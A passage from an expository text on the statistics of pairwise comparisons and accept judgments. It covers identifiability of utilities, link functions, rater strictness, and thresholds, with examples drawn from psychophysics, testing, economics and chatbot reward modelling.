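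The condition is necessary. If one group won every comparison with the other, doubling the strengths of all its members would always make the results more probable, so no finite strengths would fit best. If the groups were never compared with each other, the data would not determine their relative strengths. The condition is also sufficient, because when chains of wins run both ways between two options, moving their strengths far apart makes some recorded win extremely improbable.

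Butler and Whelan use these chains to find what an analyst can still estimate when the condition fails. If chains run both ways between two options, the fitted win rate is strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, one option's fitted win rate is 100%. If there is no chain, any win rate fits equally well. The analyst can set aside the comparisons with a fitted rate of 100% and fit the rest as usual. Here, that puts B ahead of C by log(77/23) = 1.21 and leaves A infinitely far above both.

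Software that doesn't check for this can mislead its user. When A is undefeated, each round of Zermelo's update adds a roughly constant amount to A's odds against B, so A's utility grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its lead over B is about 5.3 after 100 rounds and 7.6 after 1,000. A program that stops once the changes are small will print a finite number that depends mainly on when it stopped.

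The usual remedy is to add prior information. Newman assumes that, before any comparisons, an option's chance of beating an average rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every option one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against a rival of strength 1. Ford's condition then always holds. In the example, A's lead over B becomes 4.9. It would be about 7.2 if A had beaten each rival 1,000 times out of 1,000, because the estimate for an undefeated option depends partly on how many comparisons it has won.

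*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that Ford's condition can be checked only after the results are in. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that the condition holds with high probability when there are many options and the comparisons link them well. But chatbot training data often have only a single judgment for each pair of answers, so every winner is undefeated. A neural reward model can still learn from such data, because raising one answer's score also moves the scores of similar answers.

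### No natural zero

A quantity is *identified* if the choice probabilities determine its value, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The zero point of the utilities is not identified, because utilities of 101.2, 100.4 and 99.2 have the same differences as 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 and so give the same choice probabilities.

Analysts therefore choose a zero by convention. They may set one option's utility to zero, or they may make all the utilities sum to zero, which here gives fitted values of 0.93, 0.14 and −1.07. Newman uses the second convention and interprets an option's strength as its odds of beating an average option. That average depends on which options are in the set, so adding a terrible fourth answer would raise the utilities of A, B and C even though none of them had improved.

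A single convention is enough only if the comparisons connect all the options. Raters who judge chatbots normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so answers to different prompts are never compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that adding any function of the prompt to the rewards leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Each prompt therefore has its own free constant. If an answer about boiling eggs scores 2 and an answer about inheritance tax scores 1, the difference is not evidence that the first answer is better.

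The same thing happens inside a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun consider one that multiplies each feature of the prompt and answer by a weight and adds the results. Only features that differ between the two answers affect the likelihood. If prompt length is a feature, it cancels out of every comparison, so the comparisons can't determine its weight.

The free constants do not affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest. They also do not change how much reward a chatbot gains in training by improving its answers, because a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the chatbot writes. They do matter when a developer compares scores across prompts or discards every answer that scores below zero. That cut-off needs a real zero point, which accept judgments can supply.

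### No natural unit

The unit of utility is not identified either. A reader chooses i over j when (u_i − u_j) + ε > 0, and doubling both the utility gap and the noise changes none of her choices. A gap of 0.8 with noise of standard deviation 1.81 and a gap of 1.6 with noise of standard deviation 3.63 both give a win rate of 69%. Comparisons identify only the ratio u/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ as its link function, which sets s to 1.81 and so fixes the unit of utility relative to the noise.

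The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* warn users of this convention that a parameter can exist even if it is not identifiable. Two readers may differ in how noisy their judgments are. If the fitted gaps for one reader are twice as large as for another, she may care twice as much about the differences between answers, or she may care equally and judge them twice as consistently. The comparisons alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

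Something outside the comparisons can provide a unit. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) show that a measured quantity that affects each choice and varies continuously can fix the unit, even when the noise distribution is unspecified. Suppose readers receive a varying bonus for picking B over A. If they choose each answer half the time when the bonus is 40 cents, then A's lead is worth 40 cents for any symmetric noise distribution.

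The bonus has to take values that leave the choice uncertain. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two items whose merits differ by 1 and noise that always lies between −1 and 1. If the bonus is always above 2 or below −2, it decides every comparison, so any merit gap between 0 and 1 produces the same results.

### How inconsistency reveals distances

The argument that inconsistent choices reveal distances, and not only order, has four premises:

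1. On each occasion, a person chooses i over j when (u_i − u_j) + ε > 0.
2. The noise ε has the same distribution, symmetric about zero, for every pair.
3. The noise is spread widely enough that a larger gap always means a higher win rate.
4. The analyst knows the noise distribution, and therefore the link function F.

From these it follows that the win rate is p_ij = F(u_i − u_j), and that the analyst can recover the gap as F⁻¹(p_ij).

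Without noise, the third premise fails and comparisons reveal only the order of the utilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for comparisons between stretches of a reinforcement learning system's behaviour. There, comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward more precisely than error-free comparisons do, because only the noisy ones carry information about how much better one stretch is than another.

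The lost information matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A person who chooses without noise always prefers the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is worth 5 or 20. But the risky action is worth −2.5 on average if the prize is worth 5, and +5 if it is worth 20, so we cannot tell from her comparisons of outcomes which action is better.

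Noise helps only up to a point, since a very noisy judge chooses almost at random. For a fixed number of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the relative error in an estimated gap is smallest when the better option wins about 92% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is then about 15% of the gap, compared with 27% when the better option wins 69% of the time and about 200% when it wins 52.5% of the time.

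#### How much depends on the link function

Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise. To see how heavily, we can drop the assumption that the analyst knows F and keep the other three assumptions.

If the win rates are exactly 69% for A over B, 77% for B over C and 88% for A over C, then B's lead over C must be larger than A's lead over B, because larger gaps give higher win rates. We can't infer anything more from these win rates. B's lead over C could be 1.01 times A's lead over B or 50 times, because we can draw an increasing curve through the three points for any ratio above 1.

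This changes a great deal if we make the mild assumption that the noise in the difference has a single peak at zero, as the normal and logistic distributions do. The link function then becomes less steep as the gap grows. To fit all three win rates under this assumption, B's lead over C must be between 1.42 and 1.73 times A's lead over B. The logistic curve gives 1.51 and the normal curve 1.49. So for ordinary win rates, most of the information about relative distances comes from assuming that the noise is single-peaked and the same for every pair, and little comes from the choice between the two standard curves.

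With more answers to compare, the analyst could drop even that assumption. If A beats some answer D exactly as often as D beats B, then D lies halfway between A and B under any link function that satisfies the other premises. With enough answers, she could mark out equal steps along the whole scale. If she assumes a standard link function, she doesn't need to find all those intermediate answers.

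The choice between the logistic and normal curves matters more when win rates are close to 0% or 100%. Under the logistic curve, the utility gap implied by a 99% win rate is 5.7 times the gap implied by a 69% win rate, compared with 4.7 times under the normal curve.

#### When the noise differs between pairs

Utility estimates depend more on the assumption that the noise is the same for every pair than on any assumption about its shape. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) supposes that people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, so the log odds for each pair are the utility gap times a multiplier for that pair. A low multiplier has the same effect as a lot of noise. The paper proves that, under this model, any utilities with the right order can fit the data perfectly.

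For instance, utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for A, B and C have gaps of 9, 1 and 10. Multiplying these gaps by 0.089, 1.21 and 0.199 gives log odds of 0.80, 1.21 and 1.99, which match the observed win rates. If people also have default leanings that vary from pair to pair, the comparisons don't even determine the order of the utilities. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because all of these explanations have equally high likelihood.

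A related problem arises when the correlation between reactions, which Thurstone assumed to be constant, differs from pair to pair. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise normal but allows its variances and correlations to vary freely. It proves that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities, variances and correlations produce identical pairwise win rates.

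In the example of the car and the two buses, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so only choices among all three can show that the buses are near-duplicates.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that choices among three options are enough to identify both the average utilities and the correlations, up to the usual choice of zero and unit. They also give an efficient method for learning both from rankings of three options. The number of rankings it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, but the bound also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every possible ranking of three options. If γ is 0.1, that factor is 10²⁴, so the bound shows that learning is possible but is not a realistic estimate of how many rankings to collect.

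### Ranking when the noise is unknown

An analyst who only needs to rank the options can use weaker assumptions. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, work out how much feedback she needs when she doesn't know the noise distribution. In each round, a person sees the same k options, and their reaction to each is its utility plus noise. The person then reports either a full ranking or only the winner.

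They assume that the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, which is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards throughout. Such distributions have a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. The normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions are all log-concave. The analyst must also know an upper bound V on the variance of the noise.

Since no finite amount of data can reliably separate options that are almost equal, Alovisetti and colleagues ask for an *ε-accurate* ranking. Such a ranking may reverse two options only if their utilities differ by less than ε. (Here ε is a tolerance chosen by the analyst, not the noise.)

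Their method for full rankings depends on a bound that holds for every log-concave distribution. If one option's utility exceeds another's by at least ε, it comes out ahead with probability at least

1/2 + ε / (2√(6V)),

or 5/6 if that is smaller. Suppose V is 1.645, the variance of the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley–Terry model, and ε is 0.8. Any option that leads by 0.8 or more must then come out ahead at least 62.7% of the time. The true figure for Gumbel noise at a gap of exactly 0.8 is 69.0%, so the analyst gives up some precision by not knowing the distribution.

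The algorithm collects rankings until, with high confidence, its estimate of every pair's win rate is off by less than 6.4 percentage points. It then places one option above another if the estimated rate is over 56.4%. An option with a lead of 0.8 always exceeds this threshold, because its true rate is 62.7% and the (unrounded) margin is too small to bring the estimate down to the threshold. A worse option never exceeds it, because its true rate is at most 50%. Pairs with a smaller lead than 0.8 may go in any order consistent with the rest.

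Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

- V/ε² when the person gives a full ranking;
- V/(P_min ε²) when the person names only the winner, where P_min is the winning probability of the option that wins least often.

Halving the tolerance therefore requires four times as many rounds, and doubling the variance requires twice as many. Alovisetti and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no method can improve on these rates in the worst case. With only two options, the two kinds of feedback are the same.

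Recording only the winner requires more data because weak options rarely win, and the analyst learns little about their order until they do. In the earlier example of a choice among all three answers, C wins 8.5% of the time, so 1/P_min is about 12. The method also needs every option to have some chance of winning. Saha and Gopalan's (2019) earlier result for Luce's model did not depend on P_min. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies count mistakes. Saha and Gopalan measured the gap between options in strengths, e^u, so utilities of −5 and −6 become 0.0067 and 0.0025. Reversing those two options hardly counts as a mistake on that scale, although their utilities differ by a full unit.

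These guarantees cover the order of the options but give no estimate of the distances between them. They also leave the unit of utility undetermined. The rates depend on V/ε², which stays the same when we rescale the utilities and the noise together, so an analyst who doesn't know how noisy people are can't interpret a tolerance of 0.8. It is an open question whether similar results hold for heavier tails, and how they would change if the analyst could choose which options to show in each round.

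The requirement that all options have the same noise may be harder to meet than log-concavity, given Thurstone's doubts about English compositions. Suppose two plain answers each have utility 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while an eccentric answer has utility 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. All the noise is normal, and therefore log-concave. In pairwise comparisons, the eccentric answer beats each plain one about 46% of the time. When people name the best of the three, they still choose the eccentric answer about 46% of the time, but each plain answer only about 27%. Ranking the answers by how often they are named best would therefore put the worst one first.

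## Models with a single acceptance threshold

Comparisons show how good answers are relative to one another, but not whether any of them is good. A rater may prefer A to B in 69% of comparisons whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. Accept judgments provide evidence of whether an answer is good. In the *accept model* introduced earlier, a person accepts option i when u_i + ε > τ. How often she accepts it depends on u_i − τ and on the distribution of the noise ε.

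### Normal, logistic and Gumbel noise

If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, she accepts with probability Φ((u − τ)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the noise is logistic, the probability is σ(u − τ). Both curves are symmetric, so she accepts an option two units above her threshold as often as she rejects an option two units below it.

Gumbel noise gives a lopsided curve. The person rejects the option when the noise is at most τ − u, which under the Gumbel distribution happens with probability exp(−e^(u − τ)). She therefore accepts it with probability

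1 − exp(−exp(u − τ)).

For the reader whose threshold is 0.5, the three kinds of noise give these acceptance rates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the threshold | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Normal noise (s = 1.81) | 65.0% | 47.8% | 23.7% |
| Logistic noise (s = 1.81) | 66.8% | 47.5% | 21.4% |
| Gumbel noise (s = 1.28) | 86.7% | 59.5% | 23.9% |

The Gumbel rates are higher partly because Gumbel noise has a mean of 0.58 instead of zero. With Gumbel noise, an option whose utility equals the threshold is accepted 63% of the time. Lowering τ in the other two models would also raise their acceptance rates, but their curves would still have a different shape. If three answers are equally spaced in utility, and a person accepts the worst 20% of the time and the middle one 50% of the time, normal and logistic noise both predict 80% for the best answer, while Gumbel noise predicts 88%.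 This shape comes from Gumbel noise's long upper tail, which sometimes puts a poor option above the threshold, and its short lower tail, which seldom puts a good one below it.

This lopsidedness disappears in comparisons, because the difference between two independent reactions with the same noise is always symmetric. Accept judgments can reveal it, but not when a single rater judges unrelated answers. The model then has one unknown distance for each observed acceptance rate, so all three curves fit perfectly. To test the model, an analyst needs several raters who judge the same answers, or a quantity she can vary, such as price.

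### The outside option

People who turn something down usually get something else instead. A diner who rejects one restaurant walks on to the next, and a shopper who refuses a price keeps her money. Economists call this alternative the *outside option*. If its utility is τ and the person's reaction to it also fluctuates, she accepts when

u + X₁ > τ + X₀.

This has the form of a comparison, so independent Gumbel noise in X₁ and X₀ again produces the logistic curve, with acceptance probability σ(u − τ). With Gumbel noise, the reader accepts A 86.7% of the time if her threshold is fixed and 66.8% of the time if it fluctuates as much as her reaction to A does.

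A rater who marks a chatbot's answer as acceptable may have no definite alternative in mind, so describing her judgment as a comparison with an alternative fits less well than it does for the diner. But the logistic curve does not depend on that description, because a fixed threshold with logistic noise in her reaction to the answer gives the same probabilities.

### Four meanings of the threshold

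Researchers in four fields built models of this form for different purposes:

| Field | What has to pass the threshold | What τ is |
|---|---|---|
| Signal detection theory | The strength of a sensation | The observer's criterion for answering yes |
| Mental testing (the Rasch model) | A person's ability | The difficulty of a test item |
| Satisficing | The value of an offer | The person's aspiration level |
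| Price questions | The worth of a good | The price, converted into utility |

#### The observer's criterion

In the yes–no task of signal detection theory, an observer hears a burst of static that may contain a faint tone and reports whether the tone was there. The tone makes her sensation stronger on average, but the sensation varies, and she answers yes whenever it passes her criterion. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, treats the data from such experiments as estimates of the probability of a yes when the signal is present and the probability of a yes when it is absent.

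Neither probability alone shows how well an observer can hear the tone. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the tone adds 1 to the sensation. An observer with a criterion of 0.5 answers yes on 69% of the trials with a tone and 31% of the trials without one. If she becomes more cautious and moves her criterion to 1.5, these rates fall to 31% and 7%. Judging only by the trials with a tone, someone would conclude that her hearing had got worse. But on the z scale the two rates are one unit apart in both cases, so she can hear the tone as well as before. *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception* criticizes older measures of sensory thresholds for mixing up what people can sense with their criterion for reporting it.

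#### The difficulty of an item

Georg Rasch wanted to measure ability without reference to the population taking the test. His *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* gives each person a positive ability a and each test item a positive easiness b, and makes the probability of a correct answer ab/(1 + ab). With u = log a and τ = −log b, this probability is σ(u − τ). A person solves an item when her ability u, plus noise, exceeds its difficulty τ.

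Only the product ab affects the probabilities. Doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves them unchanged, so Rasch chose one item as the standard and set its easiness to 1.

When raters judge answers, the answer takes the place of the test-taker and the rater takes the place of the test item. A strict rater accepts few answers, just as few test-takers get a hard item right.

#### The aspiration level

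In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people facing complex decisions often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of looking for the best. This later became known as *satisficing*. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. She may have to accept or reject each offer before the next arrives, in which case she never gets to choose between, say, $16,000 and $25,000. This is Simon's main reply to the objection that a rational seller would prefer the higher offer.

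He also showed that a fully informed seller should set her threshold each day at the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day. Suppose she receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day she has to take whatever she is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of the second day's offers will be above that threshold, averaging $17,500, and if she gets a lower one she can expect $15,000 on the third day. Her expected price after the first day is therefore $16,250, which should be her threshold on the first day. This means she should reject an offer of $15,500 on the first day but accept the same offer on the second.

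Simon doubted that real sellers have the information for this calculation. He expected them to start high and adjust as offers came in. More generally, he suggested that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. By the same reasoning, a rater who has just read ten good answers may judge the eleventh more strictly.

In 2022, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus turned this idea into a statistical model in *A simple satisficing model*. A person looks at options in order and takes the first whose utility exceeds a threshold that has its own noise, which gives the logistic acceptance probability. The chance that she takes the second option is the chance that she rejects the first times the chance that she accepts the second, and so on down the list. If she sees the three answers in the order C, B, A, she takes C 21% of the time, B 37% and A 28%,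 and rejects all three 14% of the time. She takes A, the best answer, less often than B because she sees it last.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the threshold's noise is new for each option. But Sandorf and colleagues describe a person as having one threshold throughout a search. If so, someone who has rejected C probably has a high threshold during that search, and she is less likely to accept B than the formula implies. Sandorf and colleagues keep the threshold stable to simplify the model, but acknowledge that people may revise it. For instance, a car buyer who learns that large engines use more fuel may settle for a smaller one.

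#### The price

Economists use *contingent valuation* surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a protected wetland. Since Bishop and Heberlein introduced the format in 1979, many surveys have named a price and asked for a yes or no. Hanemann (1984), in *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses*, examined how to make statistical models of these answers consistent with utility maximization. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, extended and corrected that analysis. In the simplest logistic version, a person asked to pay price P says yes with probability

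σ(α − βP),

where α is the utility of the good and β is the utility of a dollar. The threshold is βP. Unlike an observer's criterion or a seller's aspiration level, it moves in a way the researcher controls.

Varying the price lets us measure utility in dollars. Suppose 75% of people say yes at $10 and 25% at $30. The log odds fall from 1.10 to −1.10 over $20, so β is 0.11 per dollar and one unit of utility is worth about $9.10. The typical person would pay up to α/β, or $20, and willingness to pay has a standard deviation of about $16.50.

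If the survey had asked everyone about $10, the same 75% would have fitted an average willingness to pay of $20 with that wide spread, or an average of $12 with a standard deviation of $3.30. Hanemann and Kanninen note that people must also believe the price. If they all expect the true cost to be some unknown multiple of the stated price, the data again don't identify the spread in dollars.

Hanemann and Kanninen assume that each respondent knows her own preferences with certainty. Unlike the noise in a listener's ear, the noise here represents what the researcher can't observe, including differences between people.

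The choice of curve affects the estimated value. At a price of zero, the fitted logistic curve gives 90% acceptance, which implies that one person in ten would refuse the good for free. Hanemann and Kanninen object that this can't be right if everyone regards the good as an improvement. Bishop and Heberlein's original model avoids the problem by using the logarithm of the price, so that acceptance approaches 100% as the price falls to zero. Hanemann rejected that model in 1984 as inconsistent with economic theory, but he and Kanninen later withdrew that judgment. Both curves fit 75% acceptance at $10 and 25% at $30 equally well, so only answers at other prices could show which is better. The logarithmic model, however, puts the typical willingness to pay at $17.30 instead of $20.

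Gumbel noise also appears in this literature. When price enters as a logarithm, the probability of a yes is 1 − exp(−exp(α − β log P)), which is the fixed-threshold formula with τ = β log P.

### What acceptance rates identify

Without a price or some other measured quantity, acceptance rates identify only u − τ, in units set by the noise. Adding 5 to every utility and to the threshold changes no probability. An analyst can therefore set τ to zero, which moves the utilities of A, B and C from 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 to 0.7, −0.1 and −1.3. The gaps between them stay the same, and with symmetric noise, the reader now accepts an answer more often than not if its utility is positive.

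The zero of a scale built from comparisons does not mark an acceptance threshold. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone had 250 Chicago high-school pupils say which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for every pair from a list of thirteen. He placed zero at the average of the thirteen scale values. Spaniards scored −0.35, which means that pupils liked them less than the average group on the list, but would not necessarily have refused their company.

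A meaningful zero would be especially useful for chatbot training, where comparisons leave a free constant for every prompt. If a rater applies the same threshold τ to every prompt, her accept judgments put answers about boiling eggs and answers about inheritance tax on the same scale. But she may demand more of an answer about eggs because the question is easy. If her threshold varies by prompt, her acceptance rates identify only each answer's utility minus the threshold for its prompt, which again leaves a free constant for every prompt.

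#### Thresholds that drift

Experiments on perception give reason to doubt that thresholds are stable. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, cite evidence that an observer's criterion shifts with feedback, expectations, instructions, payment and the frequency of the signal. They also argue that it fluctuates even when none of these change.

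Random variation in the threshold τ acts like extra noise and flattens the acceptance curve. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, a person accepts an option one unit above a fixed threshold 84% of the time. If the threshold also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the rate falls to 76%. An analyst who assumes a fixed threshold will underestimate the distance between the option and the threshold. In simulations, Vloeberghs and colleagues found that a drifting criterion lowers standard estimates of how well observers tell signals apart.

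Slow drift in the threshold can also make each answer seem to influence the next, because one yes tends to follow another while the threshold is low. The simulated observers showed this pattern even though their previous answers had no effect on them.

Vloeberghs and colleagues track the drift by fitting many people at once, so that data from the whole group help to estimate each individual. Their method needs about 500 judgments per person. That is modest for a laboratory, where researchers tested an earlier method on data sets of 40,000 trials or more, but it is far more than most people who rate a product or a chatbot will supply.

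### Strict and lenient raters

Differences between raters can do more damage than drift within one. Suppose a strict rater has a threshold of 1.5 and a lenient one has a threshold of −0.5. With logistic noise, their acceptance rates are:

| | A (u = 1.2) | B (u = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater (τ = 1.5) | 42.6% | 25.0% |
| Lenient rater (τ = −0.5) | 84.6% | 71.1% |

Both raters accept answer A more often than answer B. But if the strict rater judges only A and the lenient rater judges only B, the pooled acceptance rates are 42.6% for A and 71.1% for B, so B looks much better. Collecting more judgments in the same way would make the analyst more confident in this wrong order.

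The order also reverses under less extreme assignments, once strict raters supply more than about 68% of A's judgments and less than 32% of B's. This could happen if A answers technical questions that attract demanding users. Developers have little control over who judges what, because few users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only 1–3%.

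Assigning raters at random prevents the reversal but still distorts the distances. If each rater supplies half the judgments of each answer, A's pooled rate is 63.6% and B's is 48.0%. The gap between these rates in log odds is 0.63, but the true gap is 0.8. Mixing two thresholds flattens the pooled curve, as drift does.

#### A parameter for each rater

The remedy is to estimate a threshold τ_r for each rater r and model the probability of acceptance as σ(u_i − τ_r). In the table, the log odds are −0.3 and −1.1 for the strict rater and 1.7 and 0.9 for the lenient one. The gap between A and B is 0.8 in both rows, and the gap between the raters is 2.0 in both columns.

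This is the Rasch model. It meets an aim set out in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, that estimates of how easy an item is should not depend on who answered it. Rasch showed how to compare two items so that the person's parameter cancels.

His approach also lets the analyst check the model by splitting the raters into groups, whether by education, at random or by any other rule, and estimating the gap between two answers separately in each group. If the model holds, the estimates should differ only by chance. They will differ by more if some raters value brevity and others value detail, because a single strictness parameter moves a rater's threshold equally for all answers and can't represent a difference in taste.

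Even if raters have the same tastes, those who accept one answer will tend to accept others. Rasch made a similar point about intelligence tests, where correct answers to different items are highly correlated across a population simply because some people are more able than others. An analyst who pools raters might mistake the correlation between acceptances for a similarity between the answers.

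The remedy has four costs:

- **Overlap.** If the strict rater judges only A and the lenient rater judges only B, the data can't separate strictness from quality. Raters must share some answers, or a chain of shared answers must link them.
- **More judgments per rater.** Even if the answers' utilities are known and acceptance rates are near 50%, the standard error of a rater's threshold is about 2/√n after n judgments. Four judgments give a standard error of 1.0, which is half the distance between the strict and the lenient rater, and 100 judgments give 0.2. Rasch noted that comparing two people by way of the items they answered fails in practice, because tests usually contain too few items.
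- **Unusable raters.** Someone who accepts everything has an estimated threshold of minus infinity, just as an undefeated answer has an infinite utility, and her judgments carry no information about which answers are better.
- **The common zero.** Adding a constant to every utility and every threshold changes nothing, so the zero of the utilities is again a convention. The model can still estimate whether A is acceptable to the strict rater (usually not) and to the lenient one (usually). A developer who wants a single cut-off has to decide whose standard counts.

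### Where to divide good from bad

Most evidence on how people use absolute scales outside the laboratory comes from online marketplaces. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, cite findings that 74% of Airbnb reviews give five stars and that the average eBay seller has 99.3% positive ratings. They attribute such figures to rating inflation, which may arise because buyers don't want to hurt sellers or because buyers and sellers return each other's favours. High ratings alone can't establish inflation, since excellent sellers and a low threshold would produce the same u − τ. Changing the question while keeping the experiences the same provides better evidence, because any difference in the answers must then come from the threshold. Shan and colleagues report that Garg and Johari did this, and that people answered more positively when asked whether an experience was good than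 when asked whether it was the best they had ever had.

Accept judgments carry little information when nearly everything passes the threshold. Under the logistic model, the information in one judgment is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate. For a seller with 99.3% positive ratings, an analyst needs about 36 times as many ratings to estimate u − τ as precisely as for a seller with 50%.

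Shan and colleagues ask where the thresholds should lie when items are ranked by their number of positive ratings. They measure an item's quality by its percentile, from 0 to 1, and score a ranking by the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose each item gets four ratings. If all four raters approve exactly those items above the median, every item gets four approvals or none, so half of all pairs are tied and the score is 0.50. If their shared threshold lets 90% of items pass, the score falls to 0.18.

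Other designs do better:

| Design, with four ratings per item | Score |
|---|---|
| One sharp threshold for all raters, at the median | 0.50 |
| The best single scale for all raters, sharp or gradual | At most 0.73 |
| A different sharp threshold for each rater, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Each threshold chosen after seeing the earlier ratings | 0.94 |

When all raters share the same scale, a gradual one, on which better items are more likely to pass, can work better than a sharp one because the number of approvals then varies with quality. Inconsistent comparisons reveal distances for the same reason. Giving raters different sharp thresholds works better still, since this spreads the items out without adding randomness. Shan and colleagues prove that evenly spaced thresholds are optimal for this score, and that splitting any gradual scale into a lenient half and a strict half improves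 the ranking. The last design works like a binary search. If an item passes at the median, the next rater gets a stricter question, and the platform ranks items by their whole sequence of answers instead of a count.

Variation in strictness does harm in the example of A and B, but it helps here because the platform chooses the thresholds and applies the same set to every item. That condition is hard to meet. The results assume that a platform can set a rater's threshold precisely through the wording of a question, but a question such as "Was this above average?" only influences it.

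### Decisions under uncertainty

A threshold can also reveal something about a person's values. In 2021 Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied people who must decide whether to act without knowing if action is right. An official, for example, has to decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. She can make two errors: quarantining a healthy traveller, at cost c, or releasing a sick one, at cost 1 − c. (The costs add up to 1 because only their relative size affects her decision.)

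If the traveller is sick with probability q, quarantine has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and release has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Quarantine is the better choice when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to

q ≥ c.

The official therefore has a threshold probability, c, which shows how she weighs the two errors. If she releases travellers with an 8% risk and quarantines those with a 12% risk, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12, so she must consider releasing a sick traveller between 7 and 12 times as bad as quarantining a healthy one.

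Now suppose a perfect test tells her who is sick. She quarantines the sick and releases the healthy, as would any official who prefers being right to being wrong, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from any number of such decisions.

With uncertainty, the number of decisions needed depends on how often the probability falls near the threshold. To estimate c to within ε (again a tolerance, not noise) with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

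log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases around c. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Halving the tolerance only doubles the number of decisions, whereas it quadrupled the number of noisy rankings in the work of Alovisetti and colleagues. The official's threshold is sharp, so every case close to it narrows the range directly.

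This uncertainty differs from the noise in earlier models because the official's threshold is fixed and her decisions vary only with the evidence. Like the price in a survey, the evidence is a known quantity that varies from case to case and provides the unit for measuring the threshold.

A rater who approves factual answers when they are probably correct may be strict because she thinks endorsing a falsehood is much worse than rejecting a truth. This would show in her verdicts on doubtful answers, but not on answers she has been able to check.

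The method tolerates some kinds of error. For example, an emergency-room doctor deciding whom to treat for a heart attack may look at blood pressure and heart rate but ignore the other tests. Laidlaw and Russell show that an analyst who knows which information the doctor uses can recover c about as easily as before. An analyst who doesn't know may still recover c under further conditions, but their guarantee then requires about four times as many decisions to halve the allowed error in c.

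Mistaken beliefs about the risk are harder to handle, because the analysis assumes that the decision maker and the analyst both know the true probabilities. If the official believes every risk is twice as large as it is, and her c is 0.10, she will quarantine travellers once the true risk reaches 5%. An analyst would infer that she considers releasing a sick traveller 19 times as bad as quarantining a healthy one, but her actual ratio is 9. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimize expected loss, and leave open how the results would change if people distort probabilities in the ways behavioural economists describe.

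## How acceptances relate to comparisons

An analyst can convert acceptances into comparisons, or comparisons into acceptances. If a person accepts one answer and rejects another, the analyst can treat the accepted answer as the winner of a comparison. Under fairly strict assumptions, this removes the threshold. The analyst can also mark the winner of a comparison as accepted and the loser as rejected, but this creates a threshold that depends on the opposing answer.

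### A threshold that cancels

The reader whose threshold is 0.5 accepts A 66.8% of the time and B 47.5% of the time. If she judges them independently, she accepts only A with probability 0.668 × 0.525 = 0.351, and only B with probability 0.475 × 0.332 = 0.158. When she accepts exactly one, the probability that it is A is 0.351/(0.351 + 0.158) = 0.690, which equals σ(0.8), the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B.

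The match is exact. With logistic noise, the odds of accepting an answer are e^(u − τ). The probability of accepting only A, divided by the probability of accepting only B, equals the odds of accepting A divided by the odds of accepting B:

e^(u_A − τ) / e^(u_B − τ) = e^(u_A − u_B).

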